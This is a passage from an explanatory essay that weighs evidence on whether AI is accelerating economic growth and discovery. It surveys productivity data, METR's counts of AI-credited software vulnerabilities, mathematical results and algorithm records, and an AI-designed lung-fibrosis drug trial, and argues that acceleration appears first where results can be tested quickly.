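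The laboratory also tracks output, interest rates, energy use and other signs. Of its 12 indicators, two give strong evidence of a transformation, four give mild evidence and six are neutral. Overall, the laboratory finds "no decisive evidence".

The two strong ratings are weaker evidence of recent change than they seem. An indicator gets a strong rating if it is higher than 95 per cent of simulated outcomes, but the simulations start from its 2010 level and assume no trend after that. A share that has risen steadily since 2010 can therefore get a strong rating without any recent change, and both of these indicators are continuing old trends. Haver Analytics, whose data on labour's share of income run to early 2026, writes that the steep fall many people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet".

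Productivity is the more direct test, and economists disagree about how to read it. In February, Fortune (2026) reported Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, as saying that AI was everywhere except in the macroeconomic data. Others expect a J-curve, in which companies first spend heavily on a new technology and the gains appear later. But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares recent US figures with the early years of the personal computer. It finds that between 1987 and 1995 output grew by about 3 per cent a year and people worked more hours, whereas the recent productivity gains come mainly from people working fewer hours. Automation could also reduce hours, but a growth explosion would have to raise output.

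These tests can detect a gradual transformation but would give little warning of a sudden one. If an AI crossed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration this month, it would not affect the national accounts until its inventions reached customers.

### Three fields with quick tests

Statistics on discoveries should change earlier than statistics on output. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected public records from computer security, mathematics and algorithms to check whether the pace of discovery changed around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

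#### Security flaws

The sharpest acceleration is in finding vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could use to break into a program. The fourth column below scales the 2026 figures up to a full year.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 so far | Pace compared with 2025 | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36, to 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39, to 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
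| Firefox | 210 | 342, to 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927, to 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The low percentages for Firefox and Microsoft leave room for other explanations. Researchers may not mention that they used AI, or companies may be searching harder with older methods because they fear attackers who have AI. Serious flaws have also increased less than minor ones. In the first half of 2026, known vulnerabilities increased by 45 per cent from the previous six months, but the number that attackers are known to have used increased by only 10 per cent. This gap may close, because attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public.

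Jones notes that weak links delay AI's benefits but can also make it more dangerous. Economic growth requires improving nearly every link in a chain, whereas an attacker needs to break only one.

#### Mathematics

METR found a likely acceleration in mathematics, though it is hard to measure. Mathematicians submitted 377 combinatorics papers to the field's main public archive in January 2026 and 743 in July. But more papers may not mean more discoveries. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) studied papers from many fields on the same archive and found that they did not contain more theorems, tables or figures than before. Errors in mathematical theorems had not become rarer since 2022 either.

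Lists of well-known open problems are a better measure because mathematicians chose the problems in advance. In 2026, AI helped to resolve all or part of three such problems, including the Jacobian conjecture, from Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century. These results are impressive but too few to support firm conclusions. Mathematicians had been solving just under two problems a year from another list, by Ben Green, and by August 2026 they and AI had resolved two and a half more.

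The mathematician Paul Erdős left a much longer collection of unsolved problems. METR found that the rate of solutions rose in 2024 and again in 2026, when far more of them came from AI. But METR had to infer each solution's date from the year of the paper that reported it, and it has no good explanation for the 2024 rise, so it treats these data as very weak evidence.

The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted in August that almost all of today's open questions would have answers by the end of 2026, but that people would understand few of them. METR calls this view extreme. A proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, is strong evidence that a theorem follows from its assumptions. People still have to check that the formal statement means what its author intended, and decide whether the theorem is new and interesting.

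#### Algorithms

Surprisingly, METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms that it examined, which ranged from chess programs to file compression. Stockfish, the chess program in Epoch AI's estimate of research returns, has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign of a faster pace. A language model is credited with one change, which made Stockfish 0.6 per cent faster. AI has set a record in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, cutting the time by about 23 per cent, but people had made improvements of that size before.

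METR calls this a puzzle. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported that a simple AI system beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at a trivial computing cost. METR suggests several reasons why the public record does not show more:

- People have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in free use of its Mythos Preview model for that purpose.
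- Language models may be less suited to these problems, or developers may have trained them less for such work.
- AI companies may keep their best algorithms secret.
- The records may be too patchy to show a change.

Secrecy could explain missing improvements in training methods, but it doesn't explain chess or matrix multiplication well, because companies gain little by hiding a record in those areas. Alternatively, people may already have found most of the easy improvements because testing took few resources. Stockfish's developers, for example, have tested changes automatically for years.

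### From code to products

Faster coding does not automatically give people more useful software, because developers also have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what users complain about. Even a finished product may get little use, because people have limited time to try new programs. If developers released twice as many programs and people spent no more time on them, the average program would get half as much use. Customers would gain only where a new program was better than the one they already had.

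### Biology and medicine

Drug trials are a good test of AI's effect on medicine because they follow fixed rules. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target protein and to design rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the drug in 71 patients. After 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out had risen by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 on the highest daily dose and fallen by an average of 20 millilitres among the 17 on a placebo.

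The result is promising but uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, running from 11 to 186 for the drug and from −116 to 76 for the placebo. The trial mainly tested safety, and only a larger and longer one can establish whether the drug helps patients live longer.

The drug's development schedule fits Kelly's argument. Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 that they needed about 18 months to go from the target to a drug candidate. Laboratory tests and early trials then took about four more years. Even if an AI had designed the molecule in an afternoon, patients would have received it only a year and a half sooner. To shorten the testing, AI would have to find drugs with much larger effects or predict failures before trials begin.

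### Where machine-driven innovation appears first

Developers can use a quick test to train a model, since every attempt receives a score, and the trained model can then use the test to search through thousands of ideas. Fields with slow tests offer little training data and few chances to correct a mistake. The waiting times below are approximate.

| Field | What shows that a result works | Wait | Acceleration so far |
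|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws | The attack succeeds on a test machine | Minutes to hours | Sharp |
| Mathematics | A proof checker or an expert accepts the proof | Seconds to months | Likely |
| Public algorithm contests | The program beats the record | Seconds to days | None clear |
| New drugs | Patients recover in a controlled trial | Years | Faster design; trials still slow |
| Treatments for ageing | People live longer | Decades | Too early to tell |

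The pattern broadly supports the prediction that machine-driven innovation appears first where tests are fast and cheap. Algorithms are the main exception, so cheap tests are not enough. There must also be easy discoveries left to make and somebody willing to pay for the search. Old software meets both conditions, because programmers have left mistakes in it for decades and companies will pay a great deal to find them before criminals do.

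A laboratory can often measure a new material's strength or conductivity within days, but an aircraft maker also needs to know how the material behaves after twenty years of use. Molecular machines are even harder to test, because engineers would have to build the tools to make them before they could try many designs.

Most of what transhumanists want for themselves lies in fields where AI has the least opportunity to learn from its mistakes. Better tests may be the most valuable inventions in those fields. Suppose that a trial of an anti-ageing drug takes 30 years. If an AI designed a hundred more candidate drugs, patients would still wait just as long. If it instead found a reliable biomarker that cut the trial to two years, researchers could learn from 15 rounds of trials in the same period.
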